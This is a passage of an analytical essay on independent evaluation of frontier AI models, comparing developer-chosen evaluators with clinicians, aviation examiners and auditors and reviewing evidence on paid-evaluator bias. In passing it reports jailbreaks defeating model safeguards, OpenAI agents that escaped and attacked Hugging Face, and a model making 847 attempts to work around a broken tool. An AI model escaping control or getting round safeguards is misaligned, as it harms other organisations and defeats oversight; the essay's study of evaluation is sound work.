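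The institute has published unwelcome results. In May 2024 it reported that simple jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, worked on every model it tried them on, but it didn't name the models. That November the British and American institutes published a joint report that did name its subject, a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet released about a month earlier. The American testers said that publicly known jailbreaks had defeated its safeguards in most cases. Findings like these are fairly easy to publish, because nearly every model had the same weakness and no developer looked much worse than its rivals.

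The American institute has much less money. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. METR announced commitments of about seven times that amount in six months. A bill before Congress would give the center $20 million a year, though the bill's sponsor, Rep. Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the experts the center needs can easily earn more elsewhere.

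Working with companies is one way to fill that gap. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The government chose the subject, and Scale AI developed the questions and tested about 30 models on them. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. But Scale isn't independent of developers, because Meta, which builds its own models, bought 49% of it in 2025.

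Both institutes still need developers' permission to test unreleased models. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the American center, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). That is better access than many private evaluators get. But the agreements are voluntary, and the center had no permanent legal basis, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware).

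In practice, a company may find it harder to refuse the government than to refuse METR, as OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 suggests. But this pressure depends on who is in office and which companies they favour.

### Political interests

The American center's recent history shows how quickly politics can affect a government evaluator. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job as its director after four days. White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, a company with which the administration was in open dispute. A director's ties to a developer are a legitimate concern, but Burns had given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*

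In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, according to a report by *The Information* cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. By 8 November, staff were reporting to the White House and the center had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

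None of these accounts describes officials changing a test result. But the Commerce Department, which includes the center, had also briefly imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic in June. If the center now criticised an Anthropic model, readers would have to wonder whether the dispute had influenced its findings, and they might have similar doubts about praise for a company on good terms with the president.

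ABC News also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. This may be the bigger problem for public assurance, because outsiders can at least check published results for signs of bias.

Supporters of government testing can fairly answer that this center is unusually exposed. Congress could give it a director with a fixed term, a protected budget and a duty to publish. Kalkar and colleagues think the designation body they propose might be better off outside government, where political changes and public-sector salary limits would affect it less.

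Another possible safeguard is to have institutes in several countries. Ten belong to an international network that has written joint guidance for outside evaluators, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). An institute in Seoul or Paris has little stake in a quarrel between Anthropic and the White House. But few of them could replace the American institute. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined the network's three published joint tests and found that the institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for one test, but no record shows that Kenya ran a model itself.

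A government evaluator free of commercial pressure can still miss something important. Raji and colleagues note that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the AI center, tested facial recognition software for years without measuring whether it worked equally well for different racial groups. It measured this in 2019, after outside researchers had published their own audit, and found that the software could be up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

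### Whether a fund would work

A pooled fund avoids some of these political problems, but it risks capture if developers lobby the public body that approves its budget. They wouldn't need to influence any particular report, because a smaller budget would mean fewer evaluations and replications. Kalkar and colleagues want annual independent audits of the fund's accounts, which would expose misspent money but not a budget that was too small from the start.

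Evaluators would also depend on one customer, the fund, instead of several. An evaluator that displeased OpenAI today could still work for Google, but one that fell out with the fund might have no work at all. The plan partly guards against this by keeping findings from the administrator. But the designation body sees every full report, grades the evaluators' work, and passes on the grades to influence future assignments. If developers captured that body, they could use the grades to steer work toward lenient evaluators.

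Expertise is a more practical problem. The company that built a model probably knows better than a committee who can test it, and the committee will have few evaluators to choose from. Kalkar and colleagues would designate evaluators for specific subjects and let them form teams with specialists. They would also spend part of the fund on training and grants for new evaluators. In the first years, though, the committee may find only one qualified bidder for a difficult job, and it could well be the one the developer would have chosen. The fund would still make that evaluator's income less dependent on the developer.

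Bidding for each model could also easily take longer than the test itself, or longer than the short notice evaluators now get before a release. The administrator could instead appoint an evaluator to a developer for a fixed period, so that someone was ready when a model arrived, but the evaluator and developer would then come to know each other well.

The hardest problem is access to the model. A fund could give evaluators secure funding, but the developer would still control the model. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the computing power, funding and model access they needed never achieved more than partial independence.

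Raji and colleagues answer that every audit scheme they surveyed gives auditors some access to confidential information, so secrecy is no reason to exempt AI companies. Kalkar and colleagues would make this access a legal duty and let evaluators report "insufficient evidence", so that a developer couldn't pass by hiding records. The rule is sensible, but they also say that an evaluation is only evidence and that regulators and courts must decide what to do about it. If no regulator has the power to stop a release, a developer could accept a report of "insufficient evidence" and release the model anyway.

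## Evaluators compared with treating clinicians

An evaluator whom a developer keeps inviting back, and who keeps the developer's secrets, can resemble a family doctor. Patients choose their doctors, often pay them, and return to the same one for years, yet few people think this makes the diagnosis worthless. If the two roles were really alike, there would be less reason to stop developers from choosing and paying their evaluators.

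A treating clinician is a doctor or therapist whose duty is to their patient. The table compares this role with that of a developer-selected evaluator.

| | Treating clinician | Developer-selected evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Whom they serve | The patient | The developer, which acts on the findings, and the public, which relies on them |
| Who pays | The patient, an insurer or the state | The developer, donors or the state |
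| What an unwelcome finding costs them | Usually little; a diagnosis often brings more work | Possibly future fees or access |
| Who is harmed by a miss | Mainly the patient | Users and bystanders, as well as the developer |
| How errors come to light | The patient gets worse, or another doctor notices | Often through an incident, and perhaps never |

The most important difference is who is harmed when a clinician or evaluator misses a problem. A patient who picks a careless doctor risks their own health, so they have a strong reason to want a careful one. A developer has less reason to want a careful evaluator, because others bear part of the harm from a missed fault. Suppose a thorough test would delay a release at a cost of $5 million and has a 10% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise cause $200 million of harm. The test would prevent $20 million of expected harm. A developer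 that bore all of that harm would want the test, but one that bore a tenth of it would save only $2 million and would do better with a less thorough evaluator. With these figures, the developer gains from the test only if it bears more than a quarter of the harm.

Lawsuits and lost customers can raise the developer's share. But OpenAI's escaped agents attacked another company, Hugging Face.

Doctors also learn more from their mistakes. A doctor who misses a broken wrist will probably hear about it within weeks, because the wrist still hurts. An evaluator who overlooks a model's ability to help make a biological weapon may hear nothing, just as they would if the model were safe.

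### Which way clinicians lean

Clinicians have biases of their own. A clinician who charges for each visit or procedure, unlike one on a fixed salary, earns more by finding a condition and treating it. If a therapist charges $150 a session, a prognosis that the patient needs another 100 sessions is worth $15,000 to her. Strasburger, Gutheil and Brodsky (1997), in *On Wearing Two Hats*, argue that a therapist who offers such a prognosis in court is in effect testifying for a contingency fee, which professional ethics forbids forensic experts to accept.

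Unlike treating clinicians, who can earn more by diagnosing a serious problem, AI evaluators usually have a financial incentive against finding one, because it may end their work. Apollo Research could become an exception if its monitoring tools sell well, since it would then be selling a remedy for the problems it finds, as a clinic does.

Clinicians may also favour their patients out of loyalty. The U.S. Supreme Court considered this possibility in *Black & Decker Disability Plan v. Nord* (2003). Kenneth Nord had a desk job at a Black & Decker subsidiary and claimed disability benefits for hip and back pain. His own doctors thought he could not work. The company sent him to a neurologist, who agreed that he had degenerative disc disease and chronic pain but thought he could do sedentary work with medication. Black & Decker, which both funded and ran the benefit plan, refused the claim.

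A lower court ruled for Nord because the plan had not adequately justified rejecting his doctors' opinions. In an earlier case, the same court had worried that doctors whom benefit plans hire repeatedly have an incentive to find people fit for work, to save the plans money and protect their own consulting arrangements. The U.S. Supreme Court did not question that concern, but added that a treating physician, "in a close case, may favor a finding of 'disabled'". It held unanimously that plans need not give treating doctors' opinions special weight. The Court had no data on the strength of either incentive, and suggested that empirical research might settle whether deferring to treating doctors makes decisions more accurate.

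An AI evaluator is more like a consultant whom a plan keeps hiring than like Nord's own doctors, because the party that hires the consultant prefers one answer. Nord's case also suggests that bias can most easily affect how evaluators interpret findings, since all the doctors agreed about his disease but disagreed about what it meant for his job. Two evaluators could likewise agree that a model broke into a test network on three of 20 attempts, but disagree about whether that is a reason to delay its release.

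### Why a therapist should not examine her own patient

A forensic evaluator is a clinician who examines someone to inform a court, insurer or employer rather than to provide treatment. Lawyers often want a patient's therapist to do this job, since the therapist already knows the patient and a second clinician costs more. Developers and evaluators can make the same argument for using an evaluator who already knows the company.

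Two articles from 1997 argue against one person serving as both therapist and forensic evaluator. One of them, Greenberg and Shuman's *Irreconcilable Conflict Between Therapeutic and Forensic Roles*, lists ten differences between the jobs. For example, a therapist depends on a supportive relationship, which critical judgment can damage, while a forensic evaluator's relationship with the person is critical from the start.

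Strasburger and colleagues focus on how therapists and forensic evaluators treat evidence. A therapist may provisionally believe even an implausible story because she wants to understand how the patient sees the world, whereas a forensic evaluator checks even a plausible one against medical and work records and the accounts of relatives, employers and police officers. A therapist who investigated her patient like that would soon lose the patient's trust. She may also be confident that a patient has post-traumatic stress disorder without being able to tell a court which event caused it.

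The same conflict could arise inside an AI company. An evaluator who helps engineers repair their monitoring software has good reason to accept their description of how it works, because the engineers also want the repair to succeed, but one who reports to the public has to check whether that description is true.

Not all clinicians accepted the argument for separating the roles. In a 1989 survey cited by Strasburger and colleagues, 14.5% of members of one forensic science academy thought that combining them raised an ethical problem, and 71% did not. *Psychotherapist Versus Expert Witness*, a letter replying to the article, favoured discussing foreseeable conflicts with the patient and obtaining informed consent over imposing a flat rule. Practical pressures also sustained the dual role, including tighter reimbursement for therapy and a growing market for forensic work (Shuman, Foote and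 colleagues, 1998, *An immodest proposal*). By 2017, psychologists could describe taking only one of the two roles in each case as an ethical obligation (Neal, 2017, *Identifying the forensic psychologist role*).

The 1997 case for separating the roles relies on reasoning and professional codes, and does not measure how often dual roles distorted testimony. It is still persuasive because its strongest objection to dual roles holds even when the patient consents. A patient can accept the risk to her own therapy, but she can't accept a less reliable witness on the court's behalf. Likewise, a developer can't consent to an evaluator's conflict of interest on behalf of the people who will read the report.

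Even evaluators who do not treat the person they assess can unintentionally adopt the viewpoint of the lawyers who hired them, a bias Strasburger and colleagues call "forensic identification". Later experiments with paid experts found a similar effect. An AI evaluator who never advises the developer could still adopt the developer's viewpoint.

### Pilots and their medical examiners

The medical role most like an AI evaluator's is probably the aviation medical examiner's. In the United States, these examiners are usually private doctors whom the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises to decide whether pilots are fit to fly. The FAA's *Medical Examination Bill of Rights* lets pilots choose any examiner with the required designations. The pilot usually pays, though sometimes the employer does. Medical certificates expire, so an airline captain aged 40 or over has to pass a new examination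 every six months.

A mistake by the examiner can kill passengers and people on the ground, who had no say in choosing the examiner. California's SB 813 combines public designation of AI evaluators with private choice and payment in much the same way.

The FAA also gives pilots the right to be told about any conflict of interest that could affect their examination. This protects pilots from examiners who are biased against them, but it doesn't protect passengers when an examiner favours the pilot, because nobody has to tell the passengers. In its guide, the European Association for Aviation Psychology (EAAP) asks examiners to watch for their own conflicts, such as friendship with the pilot.

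NBAA, the American trade body for business aviation, tells pilots to choose their medical examiner wisely and says the examiner should also be their "advocate". Flying, a magazine for pilots, recommends an examiner who balances regulatory duties with advocacy. An examiner who knows the FAA's paperwork can spare a healthy pilot weeks of waiting, so this isn't advice to find a lenient doctor. But examiners are also supposed to protect the public from unfit pilots, and some of the pilots who want an advocate are unfit.

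The best available figures are at most suggestive evidence that pilots seek out lenient examiners. Canfield, Dubowski and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Pilot Fatalities and Number of Pilot Medical Examinations*, matched pilots who died in accidents between 2003 and 2012 to the examiners who had certified them. Of 7,316 examiners, 254 (3.5%) had an unusually high number of deaths among the pilots they certified, given how many examinations they did. They accounted for 1,077 of the 2,858 deaths (37.7%), compared with the 387 that the typical rate would have predicted.

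Some of that concentration is bound to be luck. The 254 examiners averaged about four deaths each when about 1.5 were expected. If deaths were random, roughly one in 15 examiners with 1.5 expected deaths would have four or more, and Canfield and colleagues picked out this group because its figures were high. The pilots these examiners examined may also have done more dangerous flying.

Canfield and colleagues looked at accident and medical records for examiners at both extremes. One examiner with a high rate had 17 deaths from 5,595 examinations, and unreported medical conditions had caused or contributed to three of them. Another had 12 deaths from 48,120 examinations, none with a medical cause. This comparison is a reason to investigate the high-rate examiners, but it covers very few people, and the data don't include pilots' reasons for choosing an examiner. Canfield and colleagues say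 the significance of the high rates is still unknown.

### What pilots hide

There is much better evidence that pilots conceal illness. In *Mental health of airline pilots in France*, an anonymous survey of 1,220 pilots, 28.3% did not want to tell their examiner about psychological symptoms because they feared losing their certificate. *Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots*, a review, puts the rate of major depression among pilots at 1.9% to 12.6%, close to that of the general population, but notes that pilots are disproportionately unlikely to disclose it.

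Lying on an American pilot's medical application can bring a fine of up to $250,000 and five years in prison, according to Plane & Pilot's *Telling The Truth On Your Medical*. Some pilots lie anyway, and a California investigation that began in 2003 led to criminal charges against 45 of them for falsifying applications. Investigators were looking for pilots fraudulently collecting disability benefits, so they discovered the lies through claims to another agency rather than through the pilots' medical examiners.

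A low count of accidents with a proven medical cause is poor evidence that pilots' medical examiners miss little. Plane & Pilot concludes that the system must be working because a medical factor plays a part in only 0.5% of accidents. But Canfield and colleagues note that investigators very rarely name a medical event as the probable cause, because sufficient evidence is so hard to find. *Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* estimates that in 2015, pilots' unreported health problems were related to 5% of fatal accidents in American general aviation, which excludes airlines, and says this is probably an underestimate. That percentage covers a different set of accidents from Plane & Pilot's. Similarly, a lack of known failures is poor evidence that an AI evaluator misses little.

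The record on concealment weakens one argument for assigning evaluators to AI developers. A pilot can hide depression from an examiner the FAA picked as easily as from one the pilot chose, and a developer can withhold records from an evaluator a public fund assigned. Assignment deals with evaluator shopping, but evaluators would also need ways to check what developers tell them.

Aviation has safeguards that AI evaluation lacks. The FAA sets medical standards for pilots and reviews a portion of the certificates that examiners issue. A pilot also generally needs the certificate to fly, whereas a developer can usually release a model whatever the evaluator concludes.

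Punishment may not be the best remedy for concealment. In the French survey, 54.0% of pilots said they would report symptoms if a procedure guaranteed that doing so wouldn't affect their careers. Many of them may have had no symptoms to report, and their answers didn't commit them to reporting any, but fear of the consequences clearly stops some pilots from disclosing symptoms. The FAA has drawn up a confidential survey of how pilots decide what to disclose, aiming to remove unnecessary barriers.

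### Who is the patient?

In the comparison with a clinician, the patient could be the model, the developer or the public. The evaluator examines the model. The developer receives the advice and pays for any repairs. The public could be harmed if the evaluator misses something, but it usually doesn't choose the evaluator or see the full results.

The forensic roles fit a safety assessment better than the medical ones. The model is like the person under examination, the developer is like the lawyer who hired the expert, and the public is like the court. But the developer also trains the model and so can change how it answers the expert's questions, which has no parallel in a courtroom.

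Treating the model as the patient makes more sense when the assessment concerns the model's welfare. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes such an assessment by an external clinical psychiatrist. The psychiatrist spent about 20 hours with an early version of the model, in half-hour sessions three or four times a week, using a psychodynamic approach, which looks for unconscious patterns and conflicts behind behaviour. The psychiatrist concluded that the model had a relatively healthy "neurotic organization". The model's main concerns were aloneness, uncertainty about its identity and a compulsion to earn its worth.

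The psychiatrist also wrote 400 emotionally charged prompts meant to provoke defensive answers, plus 75 controls. Another Claude model judged 2% of Mythos Preview's responses to be defensive, down from 15% for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic calls these assessments exploratory and acknowledges that human concepts may not describe the same processes in a model.

Anthropic's account does not name the psychiatrist or state who paid for the work. Ars Technica wrote in *AI on the couch* (2026) that "Anthropic gives Claude 20 hours of psychiatry", so the company presumably commissioned it. Anthropic also appears to have written up the results, but it printed a summary in Eleos AI Research's own voice for that group's separate outside assessment of the model's welfare. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected the Eleos material to match the latest version of Eleos's report.

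Outsiders can check very little when the clinician is unnamed and the findings appear only in the company's document. A bigger problem is that Anthropic controls the patient. In 83% of automated interviews about its circumstances, Mythos Preview's answers included the concern that training had made its reports about itself unreliable. When interviewers asked why, 96% of its explanations included Anthropic's vested interest in what those reports contained. Anthropic does have that interest, although the answers aren't independent evidence of it because training shaped them too.

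Results from a later model, Mythos 5, are another reason for caution. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos* that the model's internal signals of joy and tranquillity rose, and those of sadness and fear fell, when a question opened with a statement that it came from Anthropic's welfare team. Human patients also try to seem well in front of their doctors, but Mythos 5 was trained by the same company that employs the welfare team.

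### An adviser who works for the developer

There is still a good case for an outside adviser who acts as the developer's clinician, looking for faults early and reporting them privately to the engineers so that they can fix them. It would be only a minor problem if the developer paid the adviser, because the developer would be buying advice for its own use, and flattery would be a waste of its money. Knowing the company well would be an advantage.

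The Mythos Preview system card describes the kind of problem an adviser could catch. The model needed a software tool that returned no output, and it tried 847 times to work around the problem. Internal signals associated with desperation built up as it kept trying. Whether or not the model felt anything, the signals were evidence of a fault in the task. Anthropic says signs of negative emotion sometimes helped it find and fix poorly framed training tasks.

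Goodfire's monitoring and debugging work for OpenAI is close to a treating clinician's role. Pilots can get similar help from an aviation medicine advisory service run by the physician Quay Snyder. In an interview for *Full Disclosure* (Rosenkrans, 2014), he warns that pilots' misconceptions about their chances of keeping a certificate can harm their health and cost them money. A pilot who can ask about a symptom before seeing an examiner has less reason to hide it.

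Advice like this can't also serve as public assurance, first because it works only if the client speaks freely. According to the review *Alcohol, Cancer, Neurobiology, and Aviation Safety*, military aviators frequently admitted avoiding healthcare for fear of losing their flying status. Engineers would probably become more guarded too if they expected an adviser to publish what they told her. If she promised not to publish, they might tell her more, but the public could not infer anything from her silence.

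The second reason is that an adviser who recommended repairs to a model and then certified it would be checking her own work, like an auditor who had designed a client's software. Repairs can go wrong in ways that the original test doesn't detect. *fable and mythos model welfare*, a commentary on Anthropic's welfare assessments, claims that Anthropic's attempts to fix problems in Claude Opus 4.7 caused different problems in Opus 4.8. An evaluator who had no part in the repairs and used new tests would be better able to notice such problems.

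The developer would also decide which problems to show the adviser. A developer that asked only for help with its monitoring shouldn't cite the adviser's work as evidence that its models are safe, just as a patient who complains only of a sore knee can't use the doctor's notes as proof of a healthy heart.

The main objection is that very few people can do either job, and a strict rule would keep those who know a developer's systems best from assessing it. Strasburger and colleagues accept that a small town may have only one suitable clinician, who then has to take both roles. Combined work can also be useful to the public. METR's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring found weaknesses that the company could fix, and METR publicly reported the exercise.

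Although evaluators are scarce, the same person doesn't have to both advise a developer and vouch for it. An organisation could advise one developer and assess another, provided that it protected each company's secrets and had no stake in either. Courts distinguish between a fact witness, who describes what she saw, and an expert witness, who gives an opinion on the question before the court. Strasburger and colleagues would let a therapist be a fact witness, though they would prefer her to hand over the treatment records instead of testifying. An adviser could similarly give an independent evaluator a list of the tests she ran, the faults she found and the repairs she recommended, and let the evaluator judge whether the model is safe. The developer would have to know from the start which records the adviser might hand over.

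An adviser's confidentiality would also need an exception for serious danger to others. Therapists have one, and many countries have laws on when doctors must report an unfit pilot to the aviation authority. The exception would have to be narrow, because the more the adviser had to report, the less the developer would tell her.

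## Does payment change findings? Evidence from other fields

The psychiatrists who argued in 1997 against mixing treatment with testimony had no measurements of how far experts shift toward the side that hires them. Researchers have since measured this in court experts, auditors, credit-rating agencies and drug trials. None of these studies involved AI. In most of them, the evaluator's client changed along with who paid, so they are better evidence about the effect of the whole relationship between evaluator and client than about the effect of payment alone.

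### Auditors and agents

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment in which 139 auditors from one of America's four largest accounting firms judged five accounting problems with no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%. If the role had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time.

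That effect is modest, but it came from a few words in a hypothetical case, with no fee and no client to meet. The auditors also had reasons to be careful, since they had all recently joined from Arthur Andersen after its collapse and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The title may have made them stricter, or it may have let them guess what the researchers expected to find.

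Some of the auditors worked out their own figures before assessing the company's, and the others worked out theirs afterwards. The order made no detectable difference, so the experiment gave no sign that assessing the company's figures first made auditors more lenient. This is a little reassuring about evaluators who review a developer's risk report instead of running their own tests.

A second experiment tested forms of payment. In groups of four, a buyer and a seller, each advised by an agent, negotiated the sale of a fictional company. Each agent then gave a valuation that only the experimenter saw, and earned a bonus if it was close to the valuation set by a panel of experts, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.1 million,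 but those valuations averaged $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

Some agents received a fixed fee, some a share of their client's gains, and some a small fee plus whatever future business the client chose to give them. These differences had no significant effect on the private valuations. But with only 56 agents split across six combinations of side and payment, about nine in each, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. It does show that a fixed fee doesn't make an agent neutral. In a third experiment, Moore and colleagues paid every agent a fixed fee and again found a gap between the two sides, $16.5 million versus $11.3 million.

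These agents had already taken a side in public, and some may have stuck to their figures to seem consistent. AI evaluators don't normally argue a developer's case before assessing its model. The two experiments therefore apply best to an adviser who helps a developer and later vouches for its model.

### Experts hired by one side

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to do their usual work, scoring the same offenders' files on two risk scales. They led some of the experts to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. The experts had agreed to do the work in exchange for a two-day training workshop, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

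Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, though not every expert showed this bias. The largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). On the PCL-R, a 40-point scale of psychopathic traits, the two sides' averages differed by about three points in each of the three main cases. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that when the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in nearly a third of the pairs. In other settings, according to UVA Health, experts' scores on these scales rarely differ by more than a few points.

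In real cases, a lawyer can pick an expert who already favors the lawyer's side. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that field studies can't separate the effect of this selection from the effect of being hired. Murrie and Boccaccini's experiment could separate them because the researchers assigned each expert to a side. A developer that chooses its own evaluator could benefit from both effects.

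The experiment's main weakness is that it had no neutral group. Every expert believed one side had hired them, so the experiment can't show whether the findings of the prosecution's experts, the defence's experts or both shifted. Experts on both sides were paid, so it measured the effect of working for a side rather than the effect of a fee.

According to Palo Alto University's *What should forensic psychologists know about PCL-R training*, the bias was weaker on the other scale, the Static-99R, which leaves less to the expert's judgment. But experts can still choose how to present a well-defined score. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues surveyed 109 experts for *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases* and found that those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour ways of reporting the score that made the risk sound as low as possible. An AI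 evaluator could likewise get an accurate result on a standard test, then compare it with whichever earlier model made it look least worrying.

Later experiments are less consistent. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge a child's statement in a sexual abuse case. Whether they worked for the defence, the prosecuting side or the court made no significant difference to how credible they rated the statement. But in their reasoning, those working for the defence emphasised evidence against the statement more than those on the prosecuting side did.

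Half of the participants used a structured method that compares each piece of evidence with several rival explanations, but it didn't significantly reduce the bias. The sample was smaller than planned, and more than half of the participants were still students, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. Otzipka and Volbert also describe an earlier experiment in which letters from opposing parties produced no allegiance. Working for one side can bias an expert, but the size of the effect seems to depend a lot on the setting.

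### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing the terms on which evaluators work comes from a randomised trial with polluting factories. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired an auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured the pollution and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

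Under this system, auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for filing a false report, and no firm could audit a plant more than three years in a row. But auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. That was less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors presumably didn't take them.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial conducted with the regulator, covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to new terms.

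| | Ordinary terms | Trial terms |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Back-checks | No regular programme | A random 20% of readings, without warning |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

For a back-check, staff from an independent engineering college went to the plant, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, these results also determined the auditor's pay. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

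gap = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings

Suppose an auditor reports 140 units, the back-check finds 200, and the standard deviation is 100. The gap is −0.6 standard deviations, and a negative gap means the auditor reported too little pollution. The researchers averaged each auditor's gaps, then paid the most accurate half 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

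Near the end of the trial, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants audited on ordinary terms, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but the back-checks found that only 41% were. 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

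The trial terms reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. But for airborne particles, 39% of auditors' readings at trial plants still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

Several firms audited plants on both sets of terms at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the plant was on trial terms, so the trial didn't work just by attracting more honest auditors. The result supports the claim, which advocates of reform also make about AI evaluators, that an evaluator's record under one arrangement may not predict its conduct under another.

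About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants on the trial terms. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its responses to readings above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of its responses to readings just over the limit.

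The estimate of 0.21 also depends partly on a few very dirty plants on ordinary terms. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, since the plants had records of breaking the limits.

### Which part of the package worked

The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant on the new terms got the whole package. There were too few plants to test the parts separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another:

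- Back-checks alone would be weak, because an auditor who wants plants to hire it again still gains from a reputation for leniency.
- Random assignment alone would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.
- Higher pay alone would change little, because auditors could keep the extra money or share it with the plant.

There is some evidence about two parts of the trial, accuracy pay and back-checks. When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution at the trial plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This comparison was over time, so something else that changed at the trial plants that season could have caused the rise. Audit firms that had recently had a back-check also reported more accurately at plants on ordinary terms, apparently because they realised those reports might be checked too.

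The trial did not test central payment separately from the other changes. Supporters of a pooled fund can fairly cite it as evidence for combining assignment, secure payment and checks, but not as evidence that central payment alone would be enough. The trial also did not test a levy on the audited companies, because the researchers raised the money themselves.

The trial had other limits. Each year, about 30% of plants submitted no audit, with similar shares in both groups. Two years may also have been too short for plants and auditors to find ways around the new rules, such as bribing the back-checkers. Duflo and colleagues put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300, but they regard these figures as far from definitive.

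### Credit ratings

A company that issues bonds usually pays a credit-rating agency to judge how likely it is to repay them. Standard & Poor's charged investors for its corporate bond ratings until 1974, when it began charging issuers. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Standard & Poor's ratings with those given to the same bonds by Moody's, which already charged issuers. Standard & Poor's had given lower ratings than Moody's, but after it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

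The increase was concentrated in bonds that promised higher fees or had lower credit quality, where an agency had the most to gain from leniency. This study comes closest of those here to isolating the effect of payment, because the agency stayed the same and Moody's provided a benchmark. But it covers one agency making one switch, and something else that changed at Standard & Poor's around 1974 might explain part of the rise. Higher ratings also aren't necessarily less accurate, since the earlier ones may have been too harsh.

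Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies of rating agencies. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from bundles of loans, and found that the team that monitored the ratings was more accurate than the more business-minded team that issued them. Both studies are observational, but they suggest that the pressure grows with the value of the client, as DeAngelo's model of auditors would predict.

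### Emissions tests and drug trials

More competition among evaluators can make them more lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed about 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 testing stations in New York State, where drivers choose the station. Stations with more competitors nearby passed a higher share of vehicles, and were more likely to lose the customers whose vehicles they failed. The study inferred leniency from pass rates because it had no second test showing which vehicles should have failed.

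This finding complicates plans to train more AI evaluators. Having more evaluators would make it easier to replace one with a conflict of interest and would give a pooled fund more bidders. But if developers still chose their evaluators, they would also have more chances to find a lenient one.

In medicine, a study's sponsor often makes the product being tested. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review published by Cochrane, examined papers that compared drug and device studies with different sponsors. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

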